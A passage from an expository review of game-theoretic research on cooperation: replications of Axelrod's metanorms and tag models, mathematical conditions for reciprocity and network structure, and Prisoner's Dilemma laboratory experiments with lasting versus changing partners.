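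This helps explain the odd result that the norm held in almost all runs when Galán and Izquierdo raised the payoff for defecting from 3 to 10. An agent with a boldness of one seventh, the lowest level above 0, falls behind a fully vengeful population by an average of 1.15 points per round when the payoff is 3, but by only 0.15 when it is 10. Slightly bold agents therefore last longer at the higher payoff, and their occasional defections expose agents that have stopped punishing.

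How relevant the very long runs are to society is debatable. With Axelrod's settings, collapse takes about 300,000 generations. If agents had one chance to defect per day, that would be more than three thousand years, and a norm that lasted so long would hardly count as a failure. Galán and Izquierdo reply that the model does not specify how much real time a generation represents, and that a claim about sustaining a norm, rather than delaying its collapse, has to concern the long run.

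Galán and Izquierdo's other changes damage Axelrod's conclusion more because they make the norm collapse much sooner. An agent can gain at most 3 points per round by defecting, but in principle it can lose 171 for defecting and 3,078 for not punishing others. Galán and Izquierdo thought these penalties unrealistic, citing Toshio Yamagishi and Nobuyuki Takahashi's observation that people may grumble at someone who is late for a meeting but seldom at colleagues who fail to complain about the lateness. When they divided both metanorm payoffs by ten, the norm quickly collapsed and did not recover.

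Mahmoud and colleagues consider this obvious, because a non-punisher may now lose less than it would have lost by punishing. It is less obvious when several agents notice. In the earlier example, an agent that failed to punish would still lose 2.43 points on average, slightly more than the 2 points it would lose by punishing. But the incentive to punish is now so weak that it disappears when defections are a little harder to see.

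Galán and Izquierdo also tried three other ways of giving successful agents more offspring. In one, the program repeatedly picked two agents at random and copied the higher scorer. With this rule, populations soon abandoned the norm and were almost certain to lack it in the long run. In his article, Axelrod gives no reason to prefer his own rule to this one.

### Tied scores and mutation

Axelrod did not say what should happen when all agents have the same score. The standard deviation is then 0, so every agent is technically one standard deviation above the average and should leave two copies. Galán and Izquierdo gave every agent two copies in this case, then removed half of the copies at random to bring the population back to 20. They warned in a note that a different choice could alter the long-term results significantly.

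Mahmoud and colleagues made a different choice, letting each tied agent leave one copy. They argued that doubling everyone does nothing to favour the more successful agents, which was the purpose of Axelrod's rule. It also adds a lot of chance. In one generation of a run in which nobody was bold, five agents had a vengefulness of 0, four had 0.8 and eleven had 1. After doubling and random removal, the numbers were eight, five and seven, and average vengefulness had dropped from 0.71 to 0.55 without a single defection or punishment. With one copy each, far fewer populations collapsed:

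| Version of the metanorms game | Runs | Generations | Share ending in collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axelrod | 5 | 100 | 0% |
| Galán and Izquierdo | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | nearly 70% |
| Mahmoud and colleagues, one copy each in a tie | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 13% |
| The same, mutation rate cut to 0.1% | 50 | 400,000 | 40% |
| The same, mutation rate cut to 0.01% | 50 | 400,000 | 0% |

The effect of the mutation rate is harder to explain. Galán and Izquierdo found that collapse came much sooner at a rate of 0.1 percent than at 1 percent, and argued that rarer mutations give vengefulness more time to drift before a defection tests it. Mahmoud and colleagues also found more collapses at 0.1 percent, even though their rule for ties removes most of this drift, so something else must contribute. In further sets of ten runs, collapse was most common at a rate of about 0.5 percent, occurring in 80 percent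 of runs.

The norm may have avoided collapse at the lowest mutation rate only because the runs were too short. At 0.01 percent, a population undergoes about 4,800 mutations in 400,000 generations, compared with about 48,000 at 0.1 percent. Removing mutation did not guarantee that the norm held either. Vengefulness stayed high in almost all runs, but in some, boldness also stayed high and agents kept defecting despite the punishment.

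### Metanorms on networks

In all these simulations, every agent can see and punish every other. In *Axelrod's Metanorm Games on Networks*, Galán, Łatek and Rizi (2011) placed 50 agents on each of 6,000 networks and ran the metanorms game for 50,000 generations. A defection still hurt everyone, but only agents linked to the defector could see and punish it, and agents copied only their neighbours. To punish a non-punisher, an agent had to be linked to both the non-punisher and the defector, so that the three formed a triangle.

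Populations kept the norm for more of the time on networks with more triangles when the average number of neighbours was the same, and for less of the time on networks with more neighbours per agent when the number of triangles was the same. This makes sense because each extra neighbour is another potential defector to punish, which lowers the punisher's own score, while each triangle provides someone who can catch a non-punisher. On the three networks the researchers examined in detail, the populations spent 95, 50 and 5 percent of the time in collapse.

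Cohen and colleagues found that clustering hardly mattered, but their agents could respond only to defections in their own games. Their grid also contains no triangles, so a metanorm could not operate there. Overlapping contacts may therefore matter for norms that third parties enforce, even if pairs of reciprocators do not need them. Galán and colleagues kept every link fixed, so their study does not show whether the contacts must also last.

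Other researchers have replaced the penalties with rewards. In Toriumi and colleagues' model of social networking sites, comments reward users who post, and replies reward users who comment. The replies could give users a reason to keep taking part. *Effect of direct reciprocity and network structure on continuing prosperity of social networking services* adds reciprocity between particular users to this model.

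### Helping those with similar markers

Riolo, Cohen and Axelrod (2001), in *Evolution of cooperation without reciprocity*, asked whether cooperation could evolve without either punishment or lasting partners. Their 100 agents meet at random, seldom meet the same partner again and remember nothing. Each agent has a tolerance and a tag, which is a number between 0 and 1 that others can observe. The tag is arbitrary and could stand for an accent or a style of hat.

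In each generation, every agent gets three chances to help another agent chosen at random. When an agent helps, it loses 0.1 points and the recipient gains 1. An agent helps if the difference between the two agents' tags is no greater than its own tolerance. For example, an agent with a tag of 0.50 and a tolerance of 0.02 helps a partner with a tag of 0.51 but not one with a tag of 0.55.

Each agent then compares its score with another randomly chosen agent's, and the higher scorer passes on its tag and tolerance. One offspring in ten receives a new random tag. One in ten also has its tolerance changed slightly, though never below 0.

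Across 30 runs of 30,000 generations each, agents helped in 73.6 percent of encounters. They started out tolerant and helped about two thirds of the time, but the less tolerant ones received more help than they gave and soon took over. In a typical run, the rate of helping had fallen to 43 percent by generation 70. Then a small group with nearly identical tags formed by chance. Its members helped each other, prospered and multiplied until they made up 75 to 80 percent of the population.

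No such group lasts forever. Suppose everyone has a tag of 0.50 and a tolerance of 0.02, and a mutant appears with a tag of 0.515 and a tolerance of 0.005. The others help the mutant, but it does not help them. It averages 3 points per generation while they average 2.7, so its descendants replace them. These descendants share a tag, so they help each other and cooperation recovers. It lasts until their tolerance drifts upwards and another such mutant appears. *A Minimal Model for Tag-based Cooperation* (2003) attributes these cycles to random changes that make intolerant agents tolerant more often than the reverse. Setting the minimum tolerance at 0 produces this imbalance, because an agent at the minimum can only become more tolerant.

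The result depends heavily on the number of chances to help and the cost of helping. With two chances to help per generation instead of three, agents helped in only 4.3 percent of encounters. With three chances but a cost of 0.5 instead of 0.1, they helped in 24.7 percent.

### The dispute over compulsory help

The biologists Gilbert Roberts and Thomas Sherratt objected in 2002 that the model forces some agents to cooperate. Tolerance can't be negative, and a difference of 0 never exceeds it, so two agents with identical tags must help each other. This rule affects most encounters, since about 97 percent of a dominant group soon have exactly the same tag. Roberts and Sherratt rebuilt the model and let tolerance fall very slightly below 0, so that agents could refuse to help anyone. The rate of helping dropped from 73.6 to 1.5 percent.

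Riolo, Cohen and Axelrod reproduced this result but replied that the new version too often created agents that never help. When an agent's tolerance is 0, half of all changes to that tolerance produce such an agent. In a more general model with less of this bias, they found that similarity could still support cooperation, depending on the cost of helping, the number of encounters and the way agents adapt. They did not dispute that free riders can invade any particular group, but argued that new groups can form fast enough to keep the overall rate of helping high. They gave no rates of helping for the more general model in their reply, so it is hard to tell how wide a range of conditions favours cooperation.

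In later work, Axelrod came somewhat closer to the critics' view, finding that tags alone may not sustain widespread cooperation unless agents are already biased towards helping those like themselves. Tags did support cooperation in the presence of cheats when the population's structure limited who met whom.

Edmonds and Hales (2003) re-implemented the model in *Replication, Replication and Replication*. At first their version matched the original at three encounters per generation but not at two, where its agents helped 42.6 percent of the time instead of 4.3. To rule out a mistake of their own, they independently wrote a second program, which matched their first. They traced the difference to tied scores. The original article specifies that the higher scorer reproduces but not what happens in a tie. Edmonds and Hales had chosen between tied agents at random. When they instead let the agent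 making the comparison keep its place, their results matched the published ones.

They then changed other details. The table gives the percentage of encounters in which agents helped:

| Version of the tag model | Two encounters | Three encounters |
|---|---|---|
| Riolo and colleagues | 4.3 | 73.6 |
| Rebuilt, ties decided at random | 42.6 | 73.7 |
| Rebuilt, agent keeps its place in a tie | 4.4 | 73.7 |
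| Tags must differ by less than the tolerance | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Tolerance always 0, ties decided at random | 65.4 | 75.3 |
| Slight errors in copying tags, ties decided at random | 3.1 | 4.0 |

When agents helped only if the difference between tags was strictly less than their tolerance, agents with a tolerance of 0 helped nobody, and helping disappeared. Under the original rule, agents with a tolerance of 0 helped only exact copies of themselves. When all agents had this tolerance, they helped slightly more than in the original model. Small errors in copying tags, which left relatives similar but not identical, nearly eliminated helping. These tests show that agents in the original model cooperated mainly because they had to help identical copies, and that tolerance of merely similar agents contributed little.

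However, the result with zero tolerance depends on how the program treats ties. When agents kept their place in a tie, nobody helped in the three-encounter version, probably because no two agents start with the same tag, so nobody helps, everyone scores 0 and no tag is ever copied. Under the original rule for ties, some tolerance was apparently necessary for cooperation to start, though it did little to maintain it.

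Edmonds and Hales concluded that requiring agents to help others with identical inherited tags can establish cooperation if groups of these agents can copy themselves exactly. This finding is much narrower than the original, and it applies poorly to accents and customs, which people seldom copy exactly.

### What re-implementation can reveal

The treatment of ties mattered in both models, but neither article fully explained it. Researchers who rebuild a program from its description have to fill such gaps themselves, and they can learn which choices matter when their results differ from the published ones. Knight and colleagues instead ran the surviving tournament programs, which is a better way to find errors in the code but a worse way to find gaps in its description.

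Rebuilding a model can also show which assumptions produce its result. In the tag model, researchers could test this by removing tolerance and by making copying inexact. But Wilensky and Rand (2007) observe in *Making Models Match* that most agent-based models, apart from a few classics, have never been replicated by anyone but their original developer.

Re-implementing a model cannot show which version is closest to real life. In the metanorms game, for example, the rule for ties determines whether agents' readiness to punish drifts when nobody breaks the norm. It drifts quickly under Galán and Izquierdo's rule and stays fairly stable under Mahmoud and colleagues' rule, but neither team had evidence about people. The smaller penalties for non-punishers also lack such evidence. They seem more realistic, but this is a judgement about colleagues who are late for meetings, and only observation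 of real groups can show how often people rebuke those who stay silent.

Galán and Izquierdo's results show that Axelrod's five runs cannot on their own support the general idea that metanorms sustain norms, since equally reasonable programs give the opposite result. The collapse of one version does not refute the idea either, because, as they stress, a program is only one of many ways to express it.

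## Mathematical results on repetition and population structure

Rebuilding a program can show which details its results depend on. Showing how far those results extend requires a proof, which covers every case that meets its assumptions. Proofs usually require a simpler model, with only two or three strategies or with scores that barely affect who copies whom.

### How long a relationship Tit for Tat needs

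Axelrod worked out when a population of Tit for Tat players can resist a newcomer with any other strategy. The newcomer could use infinitely many strategies, but a Tit for Tat player's next move depends only on its partner's last move. The newcomer therefore always faces a player who is about to cooperate or one who is about to defect. A best reply can make the same choice whenever it faces the same situation, so there are only three patterns of play to check.

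If the newcomer always cooperates, it earns R/(1 − w), the same as the Tit for Tat players earn from each other. If it always defects, it earns T once and P from then on, a total of T + wP/(1 − w). It can also defect whenever Tit for Tat is about to cooperate and cooperate whenever Tit for Tat is about to defect. It then earns T and S in turn, for a total of (T + wS)/(1 − w²). Neither of the last two patterns beats steady cooperation if

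w ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) and w ≥ (T − R)/(R − S).

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the two limits are 1/2 and 2/3. Alternation sets the higher limit, so w must be at least 2/3, which means an average game of three moves or more. Cohen and colleagues use a four-move game, which they treat as equivalent to w = 0.75, just above this limit. At w = 0.75, Tit for Tat players earn 12 points from each other, while an alternating newcomer earns about 11.4 against them and a constant defector 8.

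The equivalence is not exact, because a game of exactly four moves always ends on the fourth. Joss's tournament entry plays Tit for Tat but defects 10 percent of the time after its partner has cooperated. In four moves against Tit for Tat it averages about 12.15 points, slightly more than the 12 that Tit for Tat gets against itself. Its defections are random, but some fall on the last move, when Tit for Tat can no longer retaliate. Tit for Tat is therefore not quite secure in the simulated game, though it would be if the game ended at random.

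### Getting started among defectors

Always Defect can also resist any single newcomer, however much the future matters, because a lone cooperator gains nothing from partners who never cooperate. Tit for Tat therefore needs some way to get started. *Scaling the phase-planes of social dilemma strengths shows game-class changes* gives the general formulas for the four totals, shown here with their values at w = 0.75:

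| | Partner plays Tit for Tat | Partner plays Always Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Tit for Tat earns | R/(1 − w) = 12 | S + wP/(1 − w) = 3 |
| Always Defect earns | T + wP/(1 − w) = 8 | P/(1 − w) = 4 |

In four-move games with random mixing, Tit for Tat does better than Always Defect when its share x of the population is above one fifth.

Now suppose that Tit for Tat players are very rare but a share r of their meetings are with each other. Almost all defectors meet only defectors and earn 4. A Tit for Tat player earns 12r + 3(1 − r), which is more than 4 if r is above 1/9. This threshold is lower than the one fifth needed in a well-mixed population, where every increase in Tit for Tat also gives defectors more first moves to exploit.

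Both thresholds fall quickly as games get longer:

| w | Average number of moves | Share of a randomly mixing population needed | Share of meetings with own kind needed when rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | no share is enough | 20% |
| 0.67 | 3 | 33% | 14% |
| 0.75 | 4 | 20% | 11% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 6% | 5% |

Assortment connects the two thresholds. Suppose that each player meets its own kind with probability r and otherwise meets a random member of the population. At w = 0.75, Tit for Tat then outscores Always Defect when

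9r + 5(1 − r)x > 1.

Setting r to 0 gives the one-fifth threshold for x, and setting x close to 0 gives a threshold of one ninth for r. Even a little assortment lowers the share Tit for Tat needs, from 20 percent of the population to about 12 percent at r = 0.05.

Players who always cooperate need far more assortment than Tit for Tat players. They earn 12 points from each other and nothing from a defector, who earns 20 from them. When rare, they need more than a third of their meetings to be with each other. When common, they can keep defectors out only if r is above one half. Tit for Tat, once common, can keep out Always Defect without any assortment. Reciprocity is a kind of assortment between moves instead of players, since a Tit for Tat player cooperates four times with another Tit for Tat player but only once with a defector.

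These figures allow a rough check on the simulations. In a population with only two strategies, r equals the slope of a regression of partners' strategies on a player's own. Cohen and colleagues measured a slope of 0.158 among agents with fixed partners, above the one ninth (0.111) that Tit for Tat needs, and found no significant relation under random mixing. The comparison is only suggestive because their populations contained many strategies, but it is consistent with the recovery they observed.

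### Why no strategy wins for good

Axelrod's condition rules out newcomers that do better than the natives, but not newcomers that do equally well. Maynard Smith's stricter concept of an evolutionarily stable strategy requires every newcomer either to score less against the natives than they score against each other, or to score the same against them but less against its own kind than the natives score against it. Tit for Tat fails this test because players who always cooperate score the same as it does, both against Tit for Tat and against each other.

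The tie matters because such players can spread by luck. In a population of N players, a single mutant that scores the same as everyone else has a 1/N chance of eventually taking over. Defectors can gain an advantage before that happens. At w = 0.75, a defector earns 8 points from Tit for Tat and 20 from an unconditional cooperator, so it outscores the natives, who earn 12 from each other, once more than a third of them cooperate unconditionally.

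Boyd and Lorberbaum (1987), in *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game*, showed that whatever pure strategy a population uses, some combination of newcomers can displace it if future rounds matter enough. A pure strategy is one that involves no randomness.

In a population playing Tit for Tat, the newcomers can be Tit for Two Tats, which is more forgiving, and Suspicious Tit for Tat, which defects on the first move and then copies its partner. Tit for Two Tats and Tit for Tat do equally well as long as everybody cooperates. But when Tit for Tat meets a suspicious player, the two take turns defecting, and Tit for Tat earns about 8.6 points at w = 0.75. Tit for Two Tats doesn't retaliate against the opening defection, so both players cooperate from the second move on and it earns 9. Tit for Two Tats therefore does better than Tit for Tat as long as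 a few suspicious players are around.

Tit for Two Tats has this advantage whenever w is greater than (T − R)/(R − S), the same condition that protects Tit for Tat against alternation. Relationships long enough to make alternating defection unprofitable therefore also make forgiveness profitable, so Tit for Tat is safe from both kinds of newcomer only when w is exactly at the limit and everyone ties.

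A population using one pure strategy never encounters most of the possible histories of play. A mutant can therefore respond differently to those histories without scoring any worse, until another newcomer makes them happen. Mistakes can remove this problem, because they make every history happen sometimes. Boyd later showed in *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game* that a pure strategy can then be evolutionarily stable if it is the best response to itself after every possible sequence of moves. Always Defect meets this condition, but Tit for Tat doesn't, because after a partner defects by accident, a player does better by cooperating than by retaliating and starting a series of alternating defections.

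In *No strategy can win in the repeated prisoner's dilemma* (2018), Julián García and Matthijs van Veelen concluded more broadly that if new strategies are not limited to a fixed list, every equilibrium has some sequence of mutants that leads out of it. They call this an indirect invasion, in which a neutral mutant spreads by chance and allows a strategy to invade that could not have done so before.

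Indirect invasions can end defection as well as cooperation. Suspicious Tit for Tat always defects when playing against defectors, so it can become common among them by chance. A Tit for Tat newcomer then earns about 8.6 points against suspicious players, who earn only 4 against each other. Tit for Tat keeps its lead as it spreads, because it earns 12 points against itself while suspicious players earn 11.4 against it. Once Tit for Tat is common, unconditional cooperators can drift in and defectors can follow. A population can therefore cycle from defection to cooperation and back, and a proof that a strategy resists any single mutant does not show how long that strategy will last.

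*Are there really no evolutionarily stable strategies in the iterated prisoner's dilemma?* notes that the lack of a stable strategy makes it hard to predict which strategies will persist. Researchers can more usefully ask how much of the time a population cooperates. García and van Veelen argue that this depends more on how mutations generate new strategies than on how sophisticated the strategies are. Similarly, in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024) ran 195 strategies through thousands of tournaments and found none that did well across diverse conditions.

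### The number of neighbours

Mathematicians have also studied structure without repetition, where players cannot retaliate. They usually use the donation game, in which a cooperator pays a cost c to give its partner a benefit b, and a defector does nothing. Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues (2006), in *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs and social networks*, found that a network on which everyone has k neighbours favours cooperation when

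b/c > k.

With four neighbours, the benefit must be more than four times the cost for selection to favour cooperation. Selection favours cooperation if a single cooperator in a population of N has more than a 1/N chance of taking over, which is the chance it would have if scores made no difference.

In this model, a randomly chosen player gives up its strategy and copies a neighbour, with slightly better odds for neighbours that scored higher. Suppose one neighbour cooperates and another defects. The cooperator loses c for each of its own k neighbours, or ck in total, but it tends to have more cooperators around it because copying makes neighbours alike. When scores hardly affect copying, the probability that a neighbour cooperates is 1/(k − 1) higher for a cooperator than for a defector. Each of the two candidates has k − 1 neighbours besides the player choosing between them, so the cooperator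 has, on average, one more cooperating neighbour than the defector and receives b more. The cooperator therefore scores higher on average if b is greater than ck.

The term 1/(k − 1) is the assortment r again. It is one third with four neighbours and one seventh with eight, so extra partners lower it. The calculation ignores any links between a player's neighbours, so the result depends on the number of partners but not on their overlap. Cohen and colleagues likewise found that a fixed random network did as well as a grid. Real networks are less regular. In *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs*, Allen, Lippner and Nowak (2019) replaced k with an "effective degree" for networks where ties differ in strength but every player's ties add up to the same total.

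The rule depends on many assumptions. The population must be much larger than k, and each player must always cooperate or always defect, treating all neighbours alike. Scores must have only a slight effect on copying (weak selection). If players also consider keeping their own strategy when they update, b/c must exceed k + 2. If the program instead picks a successful player first and then lets it replace a random neighbour, no ratio is high enough.

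*Cooperation Prevails When Individuals Adjust Their Social Ties* points out that players in this study and a related one could change their strategies but not their neighbours. The rule therefore assumes context preservation. Constantly reshuffling neighbours would destroy the similarity between them that the derivation depends on.

Axelrod's payoffs do not fit the donation game, in which T + S always equals R + P. A more general condition appears in *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations*. Under weak selection, almost any structured population favours strategy A over strategy B if

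σ(A against A) + (A against B) > (B against A) + σ(B against B),

where each bracket stands for the first strategy's payoff against the second. The number σ depends on the structure and the update rule. It is 1 for a large, randomly mixing population and (k + 1)/(k − 1) under the rule of Ohtsuki and colleagues.

For a single move with Axelrod's payoffs, cooperators need 3σ > 5 + σ, so σ must be above 2.5. With four neighbours, σ is only about 1.67. This agrees with Hauert's conclusion that players without memory end up defecting at these payoffs.

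For the four-move game, the same condition becomes 12σ + 3 > 8 + 4σ, which is true whenever σ is above 5/8. Even random mixing, with σ = 1, should therefore favour Tit for Tat over Always Defect, yet Cohen and colleagues' randomly mixing populations spent nearly all their time defecting.

The formula is correct under its assumptions, but the simulation doesn't meet them, so neither b/c > k nor its generalisation can predict what happens in that experiment. The formula compares two strategies, while the simulated agents could adopt any values of y, p and q, and many of them were easy to exploit. It also assumes weak selection, while the agents copied the best scorer they had met, even if it was ahead by a fraction of a point, which is close to the opposite.

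*Evolutionary Dynamics of Variable Games in Structured Populations* (2026) lets the game vary and derives a condition that weights the strength of each dilemma by how often it occurs. Games among more than two players are harder to analyze. *Evolutionary Games of Multiplayer Cooperation on Graphs* (Peña, Wu and colleagues, 2016) reports that most analytical results on networks leave out these games unless their payoffs are linear. This excludes many group norms, such as those in which a shared good is lost once too few people contribute.

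### Repetition and structure together

*Direct reciprocity in structured populations* (van Veelen, García and colleagues, 2012) combined the two lines of work. Its simulated players could use any strategy that a finite-state automaton can carry out. Such an automaton is a machine with a limited number of internal states, each of which specifies a move and the state to enter after each possible reply. Mutations could add, remove or rewire states, so there was no fixed list of strategies.

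Repetition alone did not produce high cooperation in these populations. Because of indirect invasion, they swung between cooperation and defection, and defection was considerably more common. When the researchers added a small amount of assortment, players reached high cooperation using conditional strategies like those people use.

The combination works so well because assortment makes cooperation harder to invade and defection easier to invade, as the four-move totals show. Without assortment, defectors can invade a mixture of Tit for Tat players and unconditional cooperators once the unconditional cooperators exceed one third of it. With r = 0.2, a fifth of a defector's meetings are with other defectors, and defectors can invade only if unconditional cooperators exceed half of the mixture. Tit for Tat can also invade a population of defectors directly when r is above one ninth, without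 a neutral mutant having to spread first.

In *Direct Reciprocity in Spatial Populations Enhances R-Reciprocity As Well As ST-Reciprocity*, Miyaji, Tanimoto and colleagues (2013) also found a strong combined effect in simulations. When players could remember one move and were placed in a spatial structure, cooperation dominated even at payoffs that strongly favour defection.

A proof about players on a ring, where each has two neighbours, shows the role of lasting partners more clearly. In *The Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma on a Cycle*, Dyer and Mohanaraj (2011) studied a version of Pavlov, a strategy that repeats its last move after earning T or R and changes it after earning P or S. At each step, a randomly chosen pair of neighbours plays one round, and each player carries its latest move into its next round, even if that is with the other neighbour.

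Under this rule, a cooperator who meets a defector switches to defection, and two defectors who meet both switch to cooperation. Dyer and Mohanaraj changed the rule so that after mutual defection each player cooperates only with some probability. They proved that if this probability is at least 0.87, everyone is very likely to be cooperating after a number of steps proportional to n log n, where n is the number of players. If the probability is too low, a ring of defectors takes exponentially long to become cooperative. If it is zero, a single defector is enough to make everyone defect, usually after about n²/2 steps.

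They also cite earlier simulations in which ordinary Pavlov players became cooperative fairly quickly on a ring but took exponentially long when anyone could meet anyone. This is probably because a defector on a ring turns its own neighbour into a defector, and the two are then likely to meet again and both switch back to cooperation. In a large mixed population, the defector moves on to new cooperators and seldom meets those it has converted. Players in this model don't copy each other, but as in the simulations of Cohen and colleagues, defection spreads less easily when defectors keep meeting the players they have exploited.

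The most general theory so far comes from Sun, Su and Wang (2025), in *Evolutionary dynamics of memory-based strategies in repeated and structured social interactions*. They split the effect of structure from the effect of repetition. A number τ describes the network: it is the b/c ratio that cooperation would need there in a single-move game, so it is close to k when everyone has k neighbours and the population is large. Another number, L, describes the available strategies, the chance that the game continues and the error rate. Repeated play then favours cooperation when b/c exceeds

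(Lτ + 1)/(τ + L),

provided that this threshold is above 1. A lower L means that repetition helps more.

For infinitely long games without errors, L is 5 if players respond to the partner's last move with a fixed choice, and about 2.2 if they respond to the last moves of both players. These values give the following thresholds for b/c:

| Population | Single move | Repeated, remembering partner's move | Repeated, remembering both moves |
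|---|---|---|---|
| Network with τ = 4 | 4 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| Network with τ = 10 | 10 | 3.4 | 1.9 |
| 50 players, everyone linked to everyone | never | 5.5 | 2.3 |

Repetition helps cooperation most in populations whose structure does little to support it. With τ = 4 and memory of the partner's move, repetition lowers the threshold from 4 to 2.3. When everyone is linked to everyone, single-move cooperation is never favoured, but repeated cooperation is. On any network with τ above 1, a ratio greater than L is always enough to favour cooperation, however many neighbours people have.

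Errors can remove this advantage. When players make fixed responses to the partner's last move, any error rate above zero sends L to infinity, and the threshold returns to its single-move value. This fits the finding that two Tit for Tat players who sometimes make mistakes eventually cooperate only half the time. Probabilistic strategies, such as those of Cohen and colleagues' agents, lose the advantage more gradually as errors increase.

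Sun and colleagues also found that longer memory helps cooperation when games are likely to continue, but short games have too little history for it to be useful. Remembering both players' moves works best in long games with few errors, while remembering only the partner's moves works better in short or error-prone games. They present these findings as a challenge to the view that long memory offers no advantage, which William Press and Freeman Dyson supported in 2012 with a result about two players. Both results can be true, because a long memory may gain nothing against a particular opponent and still help a strategy spread through a population.

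Like the b/c rule, the theory assumes weak selection, a fixed network, and new strategies so rare that one usually takes over or dies out before the next arrives. In Cohen and colleagues' simulations, dozens of new strategies appear in every period. Even in the theory's fully connected population, every pair plays a long repeated game, so comparing that population with a sparse network shows the effect of having fewer partners rather than of keeping the same ones.

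### Recognising opponents

In Sun and colleagues' model, a player applies the same rule to every neighbour and treats them differently only if they have behaved differently. In *Emergence of cooperation due to opponent-specific responses in Prisoner's Dilemma*, Morozov and Feigel (2026) instead let an individual's willingness to cooperate depend on who the opponent is. They report high levels of cooperation without relatedness, population structure or explicit reciprocal arrangements, as long as individuals can recognise an opponent consistently over multiple encounters.

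Morozov explained the model to Nautilus using payoffs of 10 points each for mutual cooperation, 20 for exploiting a cooperator, −10 for being exploited and 0 for mutual defection. This is a donation game with a benefit of 20 and a cost of 10. If each individual is equally likely to cooperate with every opponent, defection takes over in about 500 generations. If the probability can differ between opponents, groups form, and their members cooperate with some groups and cheat others.

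A newcomer does best if many others cooperate with it. If it cheats them, it earns 20 points per meeting while they earn 10 from each other, so its descendants multiply. If the descendants cooperate with each other, the population settles at a high level of cooperation, but if they don't, it collapses. A new mutant eventually displaces even a cooperative group, after a chaotic transition.

This resembles the tag model of Riolo and colleagues, in which groups with similar markers also rose and fell. But agents with identical tags in that model had to help each other, whereas members of a dominant group in this model can cheat their own kind, so it seems to escape the objection about compulsory help. Its cycles may also have something in common with indirect invasion. Before a new type appears, nobody has had to respond to it, so selection has not removed individuals that would let it exploit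 them.

The publicity for the paper overstates the established lesson of the game. In Rutgers University's *A Rutgers-led study offers a hopeful twist*, Morozov summarizes it as "cheaters always take over in the long run". That is true of players who treat everyone alike and mix at random, but Axelrod had shown by 1981 how cooperation could survive among players who respond to each other. The paper's own abstract, reprinted in Neuroscience News' *Cooperation Emerges Naturally Through Recognition*, lists reciprocity, relatedness, group competition and spatial structure as earlier explanations for cooperation.

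It is also debatable how far the model avoids relying on reciprocity. In the abstract, individuals can respond to an opponent's "patterns of behavior" as well as its appearance. Responding to appearance alone is close to using tags, but responding to past behaviour is close to reciprocity. The Hebrew University's press release on AlphaGalileo, *Cooperation Beats Selfishness More Often Than Scientists Thought*, states that cooperation does not require repeated favours, though the mechanism does require repeated meetings.

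The release describes cooperation as evolving consistently, but in the accompanying graph, which follows two simulated populations for 2,000 generations, one becomes cooperative and the other collapses into selfishness. Like repetition, recognition therefore makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. Morozov himself calls it a stretch to apply the model to modern human societies.

Sun and colleagues assume that people follow the same rule with everyone, while Morozov and Feigel assume that they don't. Proofs can't settle which assumption is closer to the truth, or whether people copy successful neighbours at all, but experiments that give people real partners and payoffs can. Some of these experiments have tested the b/c rule directly.

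## Laboratory experiments with people

In a laboratory experiment, researchers decide who plays whom and the payoff for each outcome, and the players choose how to play. Researchers can therefore test whether lasting partnerships raise cooperation and whether players copy whoever scores best, as the simulations assume. In the most relevant experiments, people play anonymously through computers and earn money according to their points.

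### One lasting partner

In *Inferring Strategies from Observations in Long Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Experiments*, Montero-Porras, Grujić and colleagues (2022) had 188 people in Brussels play for payoffs of T = 4, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. Ninety-two of them played 100 rounds with the same partner, and the other 96 had a different partner in every round. Nobody knew exactly when the game would end. Before each choice, players could see what they and their partner had done in the previous round. When partners changed, the previous partner had already gone, so the player could not reward or punish that partner's move.

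*Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (Gao and Raffo, 2026) reports that cooperation averaged 56.1 percent among people who kept the same partner and 28.5 percent among people whose partners changed. Those with lasting partners also earned more, about 2.1 points per round compared with 1.6. Different people played in the two conditions, so practice in one could not affect behaviour in the other. The paper uses these results as a benchmark for language models.

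The published counts show how often people cooperated after each outcome:

| What happened in the previous round | Lasting partner | Changing partners |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 95% | 80% |
| Player cooperated, partner defected | 57% | 59% |
| Player defected, partner cooperated | 33% | 15% |
| Both defected | 10% | 13% |

(The original table gives 77 percent for the first figure, but its own counts, 3,910 cooperative choices out of 4,122, come to 95 percent.)

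Lasting partnerships also produced strong assortment. A player who cooperated in a given round met a cooperating partner 81 percent of the time, while a player who defected met one only 24 percent of the time. With changing partners, the two figures were 30 and 28 percent, close to what chance would give.

Few people played Tit for Tat consistently. A Tit for Tat player who has just defected against a cooperator always cooperates next, but people with lasting partners cooperated in that situation only a third of the time. They also kept cooperating after more than half of their partners' unilateral defections. This second figure overstates how forgiving most people were, because those who kept cooperating with a defector contributed many more of these rounds than those who retaliated.

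To find individual strategies, Montero-Porras and colleagues grouped players by the outcomes they had experienced and how they responded. They then fitted a hidden Markov model to each group, a statistical model in which a player can pass through unobserved phases and behave differently in each. Of the 92 people with lasting partners, 30 experienced mainly mutual cooperation, 30 mainly mutual defection and 32 a mixture, so the average of 56 percent describes few of the pairs.

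Some of the successful cooperators began much like Tit for Tat players. Others behaved more like Pavlov players and often tried cooperating again after both players had defected. Many pairs settled into a steady pattern after about 25 rounds, but one pair defected for the next 50 and then cooperated for the last 25. Shorter experiments may therefore mainly record how people learn the game.

Montero-Porras and colleagues describe the division into cooperators and defectors as self-selection because members of each group played only with one another, but the players did not choose their partners. Both members of a pair also have the same number of rounds of mutual cooperation and the same number of mutual defection, so a method that groups people by outcomes will almost always put them in the same group.

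The experiment gives strong evidence that repetition helps people cooperate, but it does not isolate the effect of context preservation. Even under random mixing, Cohen and colleagues' agents played four moves with each partner and could retaliate within the game. In Brussels, people with changing partners had only one move with each one, so they also lost the usual incentive to cooperate because the same partner could respond on the next move. A closer test would have people play four-move games and change partners only between games.

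### Neighbours on a network

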